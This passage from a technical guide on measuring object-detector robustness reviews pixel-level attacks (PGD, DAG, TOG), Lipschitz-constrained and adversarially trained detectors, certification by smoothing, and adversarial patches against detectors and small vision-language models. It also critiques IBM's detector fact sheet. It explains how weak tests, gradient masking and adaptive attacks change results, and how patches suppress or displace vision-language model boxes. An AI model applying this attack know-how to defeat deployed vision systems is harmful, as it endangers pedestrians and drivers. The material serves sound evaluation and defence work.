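A budget of 3 is therefore more than three times as strict on the larger image. The tester would have to raise the budget to about 10 to allow the same 1.5 levels there.

No formula converts an ℓ2 budget into an equivalent ℓ∞ budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can turn three black pixels white, because this changes nine values by 1 and √9 = 3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels cannot do this, but can change every value in the image by 8 levels. On a 300 × 300 colour image, that change has an ℓ2 length of about 16.

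An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the image erases a change of 0.14 levels. With a budget of 1 at 1024 × 1024, an attacker restricted to whole levels could change at most 65,025 of the 3.1 million values by one level each. The tester should state whether the attacked images were rounded and whether the attacker changed them before or after resizing, since shrinking an image averages away some of the attack.

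### Limiting the network's sensitivity

Lébé and colleagues tried to make SSD robust through its architecture. Each layer of a network can magnify a difference between two images. If ten layers can each double it, a change of length 3 at the input could become a change of length 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 at the output. The largest factor by which a network can magnify a difference is its Lipschitz constant L:

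‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of 1, the output can't change by more than the input did. If the score for "car" leads the score for "background" by more than any image change within the budget can alter that lead, no such change can reverse their order.

Capping how much each layer stretches its input would be enough in theory, but the training signal fades as it passes back through many such layers. Lébé and colleagues therefore keep the weights of each convolution close to an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. They also replace the usual activation function with one that sorts values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The resulting detector, LipSSD, is only partly constrained. One pooling layer can triple the difference between two inputs, and the part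 that predicts box positions has no limit because it is unclear how well constrained networks can learn such outputs. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which improves performance on unaltered images but makes the network more sensitive to changes in the input.

They tested both versions and a standard SSD on PASCAL VOC with six white-box attacks. Two are PGD attacks of 40 steps each, one on class scores and one on box positions. DAG, with 100 steps, pushes objects towards wrong classes. The remaining three, of 50 steps each, come from a family called TOG and invent, erase or relabel objects. These are the mAP@50 scores at an ℓ2 budget of 3:

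| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| PGD on class scores | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD on box positions | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, inventing objects | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, erasing objects | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, relabelling objects | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

The standard SSD is useless under every attack. LipSSD scores between 16.6 and 52.0, depending on the attack. The figure to quote is the lowest, because an attacker who has the weights would choose the most effective attack. It is 29% of LipSSD's clean score, which is itself 22 points below the standard SSD's. Few makers would accept that loss on clean images unless they expected attacks of this kind.

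Some of LipSSD's loss in accuracy may come from the lack of pre-training. Its constraints rule out an ordinary pre-trained backbone, so it has to learn from detection images alone. Training takes about twice as long as for a standard SSD, though the finished detector runs at the same speed. Developers can make SLipSSD more robust but less accurate by lowering the temperature in the classification loss, which is set during training.

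Scores on clean images dropped much less on KITTI, a set of driving scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The standard SSD scored 79.8, SLipSSD 80.0 and LipSSD 76.8. At an attack budget of 1, the standard SSD fell to between 20.9 and 34.8, depending on the attack, while SLipSSD scored 53.8 to 76.3 and LipSSD 65.3 to 76.4. These scores under attack are not directly comparable with the much lower ones on PASCAL VOC, because the KITTI images were 1024 × 1024 pixels, which left the attacker only about a tenth as much change per value.

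KITTI also shows why a report needs the curve and not just one point on it. These are the scores under the attack that erases objects:

| ℓ2 budget on KITTI | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |

At a budget of 1, SLipSSD is slightly ahead of LipSSD, but at 3 it is more than 20 points behind. A reader who saw only the middle row would conclude the two are about equally robust.

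Robustness was much lower on LARD, the runway images. All three detectors scored about 95 on clean images, but at a budget of 1 the worst attack reduced the standard SSD to 1.6, SLipSSD to 15.4 and LipSSD to 20.3. Runways in these images are usually very small, which may explain some of the difference. The clean scores cover the whole test set of about 52,000 images, but the attacked scores cover only a random 1,000 because attacking large images is slow. Reporting both scores for the same 1,000 images would allow a more direct comparison.

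The method also worked on FCOS, the one-stage detector without default boxes. On KITTI, FCOS's worst score rose from 35.1 to 69.0, while its score on clean images fell by four points. On LARD, its worst score rose from 2.2 to 37.4, while its score on clean images fell by almost eight points.

### Training on attacked images

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it on the attacked images, adjusting the weights to minimise the same loss that the attack maximises. A detector trained this way may resist the attacks used in training better than it resists other attacks.

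Lébé and colleagues combined both approaches. They trained SSD and SLipSSD with a method called MTD, which uses attacks on class scores and box positions, and raised the test budget to 5:

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD on class scores | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD on box positions | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
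| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, inventing objects | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, erasing objects | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, relabelling objects | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

Lébé and colleagues emphasise that the combination scores higher on the four attacks absent from training, by up to 15 points. This helps against an attacker whose methods the developer can't foresee. But the combination's worst score is 13.2, against 15.1 for the adversarially trained SSD, so a white-box attacker who tries all six attacks does slightly more damage to the combination. Training details also affect the scores considerably. A version of SSD with MTD that kept batch normalisation, a common layer for stabilising training, scored only 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under its worst attack.

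A robust backbone seems to help more than a clever training loss. Li and colleagues took backbones that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained the whole detector on attacked images, with a lower learning rate for the backbone. With Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, this raised the clean score from 58.5 to 69.7 and the score under the class attack from 19.0 to 32.2. With SSD, the clean score rose from 54.8 to 58.2 and the score under the class attack from 20.7 to 25.2. Adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but developers can download backbones that have already been trained this way.

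They then compared three very different detectors on COCO, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 grey levels. Each entry is the clean mAP@50 followed by the score under the class attack:

| Detector | ResNet-50 backbone | ConvNeXt-T backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two stages) | 49.3 → 25.5 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
| FCOS (one stage) | 46.6 → 25.2 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 49.1 → 27.7 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

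Changing the backbone added 4 to 7 points under attack, while the three designs differed by at most 2.5 points when they used the same backbone. The results for one-stage and two-stage detectors under corruption and domain shift showed the same pattern.

The attacks lowered scores more on small objects than on large ones. With ResNet-50, the three detectors kept about 55% of their COCO average precision on large objects under attack, but only 37% to 42% on small ones. Missed objects and detections on background increased more than other errors. A report on a detector for distant pedestrians therefore needs to give scores under attack separately for each object size.

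### How a weak test flatters a detector

Every shortcut in an attack test makes the detector look more robust than it is. The clearest example is the evaluation of AARD, a defence for SSD that tries to recognise attacked images and process them differently. Its developers reported 41.5 mAP@50 under the class attack. Li and colleagues used the developers' code and weights and the same budget of 8 grey levels, but reduced the step size from 8 to 2. They got 0.7, compared with 1.3 for an undefended SSD.

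The step size may have mattered so much because it determines how coarse PGD's changes are. With a step size of 8 and a budget of 8, PGD starting from the original image can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8, so its changes are large. According to Li and colleagues, AARD's recogniser worked only on large changes, and a series of small steps got past it. The original test had in effect covered only one recognisable style of attack.

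Using too few attack steps can also make a detector look more robust than it is. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN on COCO with a budget of 10 grey levels. One step reduced its mAP by 17%, and ten steps reduced it by 56%, to 25.8. Ten may still be too few. With 20 steps and a budget of only 4, Li and colleagues reduced the same design's score from 62.2 to 0.1, although the two attacks also use different losses, so the number of steps may not account for the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten because someone sending thousands of queries to a live system risks discovery. That limit is sensible for comparing realistic attacks, but not for estimating a worst case. A one-step black-box test, like the one in IBM's fact sheet for an SSD, is even weaker.

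A defence can also hide the gradient without removing the weakness. If the system rounds pixel values or adds random noise before detection, the gradient may be zero or point in a useless direction, and PGD then stops making progress even though damaging changes still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence will adapt to it, for example by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The tester has to adapt too, and attack the whole system, including any filter in front of the network.

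One of Nguyen and colleagues' results shows the usual sign of a weak attack. Their white-box attack on DETR reduced its mAP by 8.0%, while an attack computed on RetinaNet reduced it by 8.8%. Knowing DETR's weights should make an attack stronger, so the white-box attack was probably failing to use them. Li and colleagues' attack reduced the score of DN-DETR, an undefended close relative of DETR, from 61.9 to 0.2. DETR therefore probably looked robust in the survey because the attack was weak, and the survey's finding that newer detectors resist attacks better needs confirmation with stronger white-box tests.

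A few checks expose most of these problems:

- Raise the budget until mAP is close to zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is broken, because a large enough change can erase the picture.
- Double the number of steps and try several step sizes. The score should stop falling before the tester stops. If more steps make the attack weaker, it is maximising the wrong thing. This happened with one of the survey's methods, whose changes shrank from about 10 grey levels to about 5 as it ran.
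- Compare the white-box attack with transferred attacks and with random noise of the same size. It should beat both. In the survey, noise alone cost Faster R-CNN between 5% and 6% of its mAP.
- Run the same code on an undefended detector, which should fail almost completely.
- For each image, keep the most damaging result from all attacks and random starts, since an attacker can do the same.

LipSSD's evaluation meets several of these conditions. It uses six attacks with many steps, the undefended SSD collapses on PASCAL VOC, and the scores fall steadily as the budget grows. But all six attacks rely on gradients, so adding a black-box attack would be useful. On KITTI, LipSSD still scored 48.9 under the position attack at a budget of 3, so the evaluation doesn't show how large a budget it takes to make the detector fail.

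An entry for the standard SSD in that test could read: "The attacker had white-box access and an ℓ2 budget of 3 (about 1.5 grey levels per value) on images of 300 × 300 pixels scaled 0 to 1. The test used six attacks of 40 to 100 steps. mAP@50 was 78.7 on clean images and 0.0 under the worst attack, DAG." A validator would also need the step sizes, the number of random starts and the code.

### Guarantees that hold for every attack

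A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can reduce performance below a stated level. For detectors, this lower limit on worst-case performance is still far below the upper limit given by attacks.

The best-known method is median smoothing, from Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*. They make 2,000 copies of an image, add strong random noise to each, clean the copies with a denoising network and run the detector on all of them. The final position of each box edge is the median over the copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.36, the proof relies on two percentiles:

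Φ(−0.36/0.25) = 7.5% and Φ(0.36/0.25) = 92.5%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the left edge of a box is at pixel 96 or below in 7.5% of the copies and at 108 or below in 92.5%. No change within the budget can then move the median left edge out of the range from 96 to 108. In practice the range is slightly wider, to allow for sampling error. The class label gets the same treatment and counts as certified only if its upper and lower limits agree.

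The ranges for the four edges of the predicted box determine the worst possible IoU. If an object is 100 × 100 pixels and every predicted edge is certain to be within 5 pixels of the true edge, the worst box is 90 × 90, with an IoU of 0.81. If the edges can be 15 pixels off, the worst box is 70 × 70, with an IoU of 0.49, so the detection no longer counts as certain at a threshold of 0.5.

Matching boxes across noisy copies is the hard part, because a detector returns a list of varying length in no fixed order. If the second box is a dog in one copy and a car in the next, the percentiles for "the second box" combine two objects and the range becomes too wide to be useful. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by location and group them by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, so a dog that appears in only some copies doesn't affect how the cars are matched. This raised the certified score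 from 1.2 to 4.2 mAP@50.

A certified score of 4.2 is still very low compared with the scores on clean images, which were 48.7 for the original YOLOv3 and 32.0 for the smoothed version. On a 300 × 300 image, the budget of 0.36 would allow an average change of less than 0.2 grey levels. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, its recall fell by only 1.1%, so its true worst-case score is probably much higher than 4.2. However, they estimated the gradient from only five noisy copies, and a stronger attack might have reduced recall further. Smoothing also makes each detection take about 2,000 times as much computation.

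Other researchers calculate the limits layer by layer, as in the ISO standard's formal proofs. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) derive the worst-case IoU this way for a runway detector, a small network with three convolutional layers. The detector returns only one box, so no matching or duplicate removal is needed. They tested the method on 40 synthetic images of 256 × 256 pixels, with noise of at most 0.002 per value, or about half a grey level if values run from 0 to 1. Lébé and colleagues report that Nirala and Sarkar (2025) later certified a modified YOLOv2 on runway crops of 128 × 128 pixels.

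The approach doesn't yet extend to detectors of ordinary size. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that computing even basic bounds for a YOLO with a 640 × 640 input may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. Their alternative covers the whole detector, including duplicate removal, but gives a weaker guarantee. They sample random changes within the budget and show, with a stated confidence, that the object remains detected under at least a given share of such changes. By their formula, about 2,400 samples are enough to bound the network's outputs for 99% of random changes with 99.9% confidence. This is useful evidence about sensor noise, but it doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one change from the remaining 1%.

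*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives another statistical guarantee. Like Sandireddy's alarm thresholds, this guarantee holds on average for new images that resemble the calibration images, but attacked images don't resemble them. A maker who writes "guaranteed" in a report should therefore state whether the guarantee covers every change within the budget or only most random ones, and whether it applies to the detector being sold or to a smoothed version of it.

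## Measuring performance under adversarial patches and altered objects

An attacker who can't edit a camera's images can still change the scene it films. A printed square on a shirt, a sticker on a road sign or a patterned coat can make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. Testing for these attacks requires a different threat model from the one used for invisible pixel changes, a control with a harmless patch, and usually some trials with a real camera.

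### What the attacker may change

A patch easily exceeds the budgets that apply to invisible changes. A 50 × 50 pixel patch covers less than 3% of a 300 × 300 image, but if it changes each of its 7,500 colour values by half the scale, the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. The budget in the SSD tests above is 3. Patches are limited by area instead. A patch can have any colours, but it has to fit on the shirt or sign, and the attacker can't change the rest of the image.

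A printed patch has to work despite colour shifts from the printer, at distances where it shrinks to a few pixels, from the side, and in sun and shade. Attackers use software to adjust the pattern over many images and simulated views. An evaluator needs to know which views the software covered, because a patch prepared only for frontal views will probably fail from the side and make the detector look more robust than it is.

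Attacks that use altered objects loosen the limit on how much area may change. The patterned clothing in *AdvSerial* (2026) covers about 85% of the body. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried patches on a car's roof and strips on the ground around it, which leave the car untouched. A threat model for such attacks should name the surfaces the attacker may alter and state whether a passer-by must still recognise the object.

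### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Size | Printed size, and share of the object's visible area |
| Placement | Where on the object, or how far beside it |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model used to design the patch, and whether the attacker had the tested detector's weights |
| Medium | Pasted into images, rendered in a 3D scene, or printed and filmed |
| Conditions | Distances, angles and light, with a result for each |
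| Trials | Number of patches, objects and separate sessions, as well as frames |
| Outcome | Misses, wrong labels, misplaced boxes and invented objects, with the IoU and confidence thresholds |
| Control | The same trials with no patch and with a harmless patch of the same size |

Reports should give patch size both in physical units and as a percentage of the object's area. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a test on images of real road signs, gives patch sizes in inches, which are easier to picture than pixels. But stop signs vary in width, so a 10-inch square patch covers 21% of a 24-inch sign and only 5% of a 48-inch one.

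The number of frames can make a trial look larger than it is. Woo and Lee filmed 7,351 frames of printed patches, but with only three cars. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists four photographs of a printed patch, with the distance, angle, object and type of failure for each. The reporting is good, but four photographs are very little evidence. The attack worked in all of them, which is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

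Comparing against a harmless patch matters because any patch hides part of the object it covers. On aerial images, an optimised patch on the car's roof cut the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 6.0, while a random patch in the same place cut it to 20.0. The random patch therefore produced about 36 of the 50 lost points, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern.

A strict IoU threshold exaggerates the attack's effect further. In *AdvSerial*, plain white, plain grey and random textures "hid" a person from YOLOv2 in 13% to 17% of cases at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and in 97% to 99% at 0.9, where the test mostly measures how tightly the detector draws its boxes.

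### A common test for detectors and vision-language models

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) proposed a test whose measure of success takes the harmless patch into account. They wanted to compare detectors with small vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply in text that can include box coordinates. These models give no confidence score, so mAP doesn't suit them.

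The test measures whether a patch worn on the chest stops a model from locating the person. Liang and colleagues designed one patch for each of eleven models, with full access to the model's weights. Each patch is a square with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. For a standing person whose box measures 1.7 by 0.6 metres, the patch is 30 centimetres wide and covers 9% of the box. They pasted the patches into 331 photographs of single people that they had not used to design the patches, and into 999 street images from Waymo, a self-driving car company. They never printed a patch, so "physical" refers only to the type of attack.

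Their measure is the conditional attack success rate:

conditional success = people located with a grey patch but not with the adversarial one / people located with a grey patch

Suppose a detector finds 160 of 200 people wearing a grey square. When they wear the adversarial patch instead, it misses 110, including 30 of the 40 it missed with the grey square. The attack's raw success rate is 110/200, or 55%. Subtracting the grey square's 20% miss rate gives 35%, which is too low because the adversarial patch could not have caused the 40 misses that occurred with the grey square. The conditional rate includes only the 160 people detected with the grey square. The detector misses 80 of them with the adversarial patch, so the rate is 80/160, or 50%.

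A buyer should still get the raw count, because the conditional rate leaves out cases where plain cardboard hides a person, which an attacker can exploit without a specially designed pattern.

Liang and colleagues divide failures into three kinds: omissions, where the model returns no box; substitutions, where its box fits the patch instead of the person; and displacements, where its box fits neither. The percentages in the table are out of the people each model had located with the grey patch. Each cell gives the figure for the photographs first, then the one for the Waymo images.

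| Model | Attack success | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detectors with fixed classes* | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 → 86.1 | 72.8 → 81.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 → 38.7 | 62.2 → 31.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 → 80.4 | 53.5 → 61.2 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 8.4 → 18.7 |
| *Text-prompted detectors* | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 → 25.3 | 15.6 → 22.4 | 0.7 → 0.3 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
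| Grounding DINO, tiny | 63.6 → 62.1 | 49.4 → 8.8 | 3.4 → 16.6 | 10.8 → 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54.9 → 40.2 | 29.9 → 1.4 | 10.7 → 18.0 | 14.3 → 20.9 |
| *Vision-language models* | | | | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 → 9.6 | 0.7 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 8.1 → 9.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 → 35.4 | 56.7 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 1.0 → 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 → 39.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.9 | 18.7 → 38.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 → 15.4 | 53.4 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 1.9 → 6.3 |
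| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 → 5.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 5.2 → 1.1 | 9.1 → 4.7 |

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not in itself protect against the attack, since the ranges of the two groups overlap widely. How a model fails depends more on how it formats its output. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each box with a special marker, and the attack suppresses that marker, so no box appears. The other three models output coordinates as ordinary text, and the attack can only move the box off target.

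Their low success rates may therefore partly reflect an attack poorly suited to them. MiniCPM-V 4.6 looks like the most robust model, with an attack success rate of 9.2%, but rewording the request raised the same patch's success rate to 42.7%. For detectors, the confidence threshold matters as much. The attack on the tiny Grounding DINO succeeded on 4.5% of people at a threshold of 0.1 and on 81.2% at 0.4.

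### Testing shift and attack together

On the Waymo images, the attack's success rate against InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but the model had located only 305 of the 999 pedestrians with the grey patch. The adversarial patch defeated it on about 108 of those 305. It returned no box for about 14 and a wrong box for about 94, whereas in the photographs nearly all its failures had been cases where it returned no box.

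Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous because a planner cannot detect the error in a well-formed box, whereas an empty answer signals a failure. This is true when a person is known to be present, as when a robot has to follow someone. But a security camera films empty scenes most of the day, so a missing box also goes unnoticed there. "Displacement" also covers both a box on a lamp-post and a slightly loose box on the person. A report would be more useful if it separated the two, for example at an IoU of 0.1.

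Liang and colleagues designed the patches on other photographs, while an attacker targeting street cameras would use street images, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the model resists attacks better on the street. Even so, neither a test of the patch on familiar images nor a test of clean street images would have revealed the change from missing boxes to wrong ones.

A test of adversarial patches under domain shift needs at least four conditions: familiar and shifted images, each with a harmless patch and with an adversarial one. Leaving one out can make the result impossible to interpret. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) reports that patches alone lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, used here to classify whole images, from 82.7% to 60.9%, and that patches combined with image noise lowered it to between 12% and 20%. The paper gives no accuracy for noise alone, so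 the noise may account for much of the second drop.

Domain shift can also weaken a patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, filmed 30 printed patches and found that they were less effective at greater distances and in brighter light. In Woo and Lee's car park, a roof patch reduced the detector's confidence to 21% of normal in shade, but only to 51–75% in sun. Tests filmed only on bright days may therefore miss the worst case.

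### Whether digital success survives printing

The closest comparison comes from Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*. They attached printed patches to seven objects, photographed each from about 300 positions, and compared the results with the usual shortcut of pasting a warped picture of the patch into a clean image. These are some of their success rates:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
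|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| All positions | All angles | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The averages are close only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. Pasting the patch greatly overstated the danger from the side and understated it from the front. Yuan and Zhang's alternative of rendering the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene did better at close range, but for frontal views beyond 3 metres it predicted 42.2% when the actual figure was 24.7%. The printed trials used a classifier, and Yuan and Zhang tested detectors (YOLOv8 and RT-DETR) only in reconstructed scenes.

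*REAP* also suggests that crude simulations exaggerate how well patches work against detectors. Hingun and colleagues digitally fitted patches to the angle and lighting of more than 14,000 real signs. Against Faster R-CNN, a 10-inch patch succeeded on 39% of signs, compared with 73% in a simple test with an artificial sign. Lighting made more difference than geometry. Because the patches were digital, the study did not measure the effects of printing and photographing them.

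Studies disagree on how much less often patches succeed in physical tests than in digital ones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept high success rates after printing and in real scenes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) found a large gap. In its tests, the choice of detector was the best predictor of an attack's success, and whether the attack was digital or physical was the second best. A digital test is useful for choosing which patches to print, but a supplier shouldn't quote its success rate as the rate in use.

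A product may also combine many frames before it acts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that three of four recent cars remembered a road sign for at least a minute after one second in view. To hide the sign, a patch has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works half the time at each of five independent moments, then

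hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ = 3%

inventing a sign: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

If a car remembers signs it has already detected, frame-by-frame results overstate the danger of attacks that hide real signs and understate the danger of attacks that make false ones appear. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but its success rate fell to 6.6% when Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory.

### From one detector to another

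Wang and colleagues used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to design patches with three published methods, then tested the patches on the four cars. The methods had reportedly transferred to other models 51.6% of the time on average. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and source model, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

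The age of the attack also seems to matter. Liang and colleagues' photographs included people wearing shirts designed to fool older detectors, and all eleven models still located at least 95% of these people.

Newer attacks may transfer better between detectors. *AdvSerial* tested patches from seven earlier methods, all designed on YOLOv2. They succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases against YOLOv2 and in 20% to 30% against Faster R-CNN, where harmless patches scored about 6%. The paper's new method scored 90% against YOLOv2 and 79% against Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. In both papers, the developers tested their own attacks. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches that transferred well to some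 detectors digitally but poorly once printed.

If a patch designed on another model fails to fool the product's detector, that is only weak evidence that the detector is safe, as with small perturbations. The supplier should also test a patch designed on the product's own weights.

### Defences and attackers who know about them

Most patch defences try to find the patch and erase it before detection. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences on eleven detectors, using patches designed to hide people. An undefended SSD had an average precision for people of 16.6, the third lowest. The lowest was a transformer, Deformable DETR, at 4.6. These are some of the results for SSD:

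| Defence | Average over patches | Worst patch | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | – | – |
| SAC | 46.8 | 23.7 | Easily gets past it |
| NutNet | 69.2 | 66.3 | Does more damage than against DIFFender |
| DIFFender | 50.8 | 39.7 | Does less damage than against NutNet |
| PAD | 69.2 | 62.0 | Does little extra damage |

PAD looks best, but it takes about 30 seconds per image and, in the printed trials, sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. Its resistance to informed attackers is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Zheng and colleagues explain that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make useful gradients hard to compute. Defences against small perturbations have looked strong for the same reason until someone adapted the attack.

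A defence can also fail against an unfamiliar pattern even when the attacker hasn't adapted to the defence. Against one patch type it hadn't been trained on, SAC left the detector with an average precision of only 4.2. Retraining on a more varied collection raised this to 71.3, although that collection didn't include the pattern either.

Hingun and colleagues instead trained detectors on patched signs. The success rate of a 10-inch patch against Faster R-CNN fell from 39% to 5%, but patches designed for each individual sign still succeeded 16% of the time. After this training, another detector, DINO, missed fewer signs with patches than without. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the patches. If it learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, it might detect a sign where there is only a patch on a wall. Their test doesn't cover that case.

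Certified defences come with proofs, but only for a stated number and size of patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one, DetectorGuard, which raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that none of the detector's boxes cover. Its guarantee applies only to objects for which the proof succeeds, and the result may be an alert rather than a correct box. A report should give the share of objects the guarantee applies to and explain what the product does after an alert.

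### What a supplier can claim, and what to publish

Testing a few patches can prove that a detector is vulnerable but not that it is safe. If a patch fails in three out of three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, because a patch with that rate would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 independent failures in a row. Even that result applies only to the same patch under the same conditions, and a different patch may succeed more often.

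"Resistant to adversarial patches" is never an honest summary. An honest entry might read as follows (the figures are invented): "We printed three published patches, 30 cm square (about 9% of the person's bounding box), and filmed them worn on the chest at 3, 6 and 9 metres, by day and at dusk. With the most effective patch, the detector missed the person throughout 21 of 60 walks, compared with 4 of 60 with a plain grey square. We did not test patches designed using this model's weights."

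The supplier can publish the patch sizes, test conditions, results and names of published methods, since these give an attacker little help. A print-ready image that defeats the current product is more dangerous because using it takes no skill, so the supplier can give the patch files and code to validators under a confidentiality agreement. If the weakness may come from a public backbone, the supplier should warn the backbone's developers before publishing, because other products may share it.

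Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers what they had found. They named five car models, four of which they had tested, but didn't reveal which result belonged to which car. This protects the companies but keeps owners from finding out whether their car is the one that misses stop signs. A supplier reporting on its own product doesn't have this reason for anonymity and should name the affected version.

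Keeping attack methods secret also makes results harder to check. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested had public code, so they had to rebuild them. One rebuilt attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, while its inventors had reported 60.5%. Once a fixed detector has replaced the vulnerable one in use, the supplier can release the old adversarial patches so that others can repeat the test.

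## A published fact sheet for a single-shot detector, examined and rewritten

IBM's fact sheet for its Object Detector contains a corruption test, an attack test, and entries for domain shift and operating conditions. Richards and colleagues published it in 2020 as a worked example of IBM's ten-question template. Six of its ten pages deal with robustness, far more than most makers publish, so even a conscientious maker could repeat its faults.

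The detector is an SSD with a MobileNetV1 backbone that recognises COCO's 80 classes. IBM reports a clean performance of 21 mAP on a subset of COCO's validation images and sets the default confidence threshold at 0.7.

### What IBM tested

For the corruption test, IBM applied Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to 100 COCO images at five severities. It then compared the detector's output on each corrupted image with its output on the clean one, using three scores that run from 0 to 1. The attack test used two of the same names with different definitions:

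| Score | Corruption test | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stability | Share of images with the same number of boxes as before | Share of images with at least as many boxes as before |
| Set stability | Labels found in both outputs, divided by all labels found in either | Share of images that keep every original label |
| Bounding box stability | Area inside boxes in both outputs, divided by area inside boxes in either | Not used |

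At the mildest severity, three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and three kinds of blur (glass, defocus and zoom) lowered stability to about 50%. Stability fell further as severity rose.

The attack test also used 100 COCO images. It was a black-box test, so the software had to estimate the gradient by adding slight random noise to an image 15 times and observing how the output changed. It then changed the pixel values in a single step by the full budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grey levels. IBM gives the results only as a graph and concludes that the detector is "not very robust" to this attack.

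The whole entry for domain shift is "No domain shift evaluation occurred." IBM lists the optimal conditions as images similar to the training data, with good resolution and lighting. It lists the poor conditions as images from a different distribution, object types the detector wasn't trained on, poor resolution and lighting, and objects that are partly cut off.

IBM deserves credit for publishing unflattering results for a model it wanted developers to use. It also gave the attack's norm, pixel scale, budgets, number of steps and number of samples, which is most of what a validator needs. It named three kinds of attack it hadn't tried and warned that a white-box or multi-step attack would probably do more damage. Even the one-line entry on domain shift is better than a blank, because a buyer knows the test still has to be done.

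### Stability compares the detector with itself

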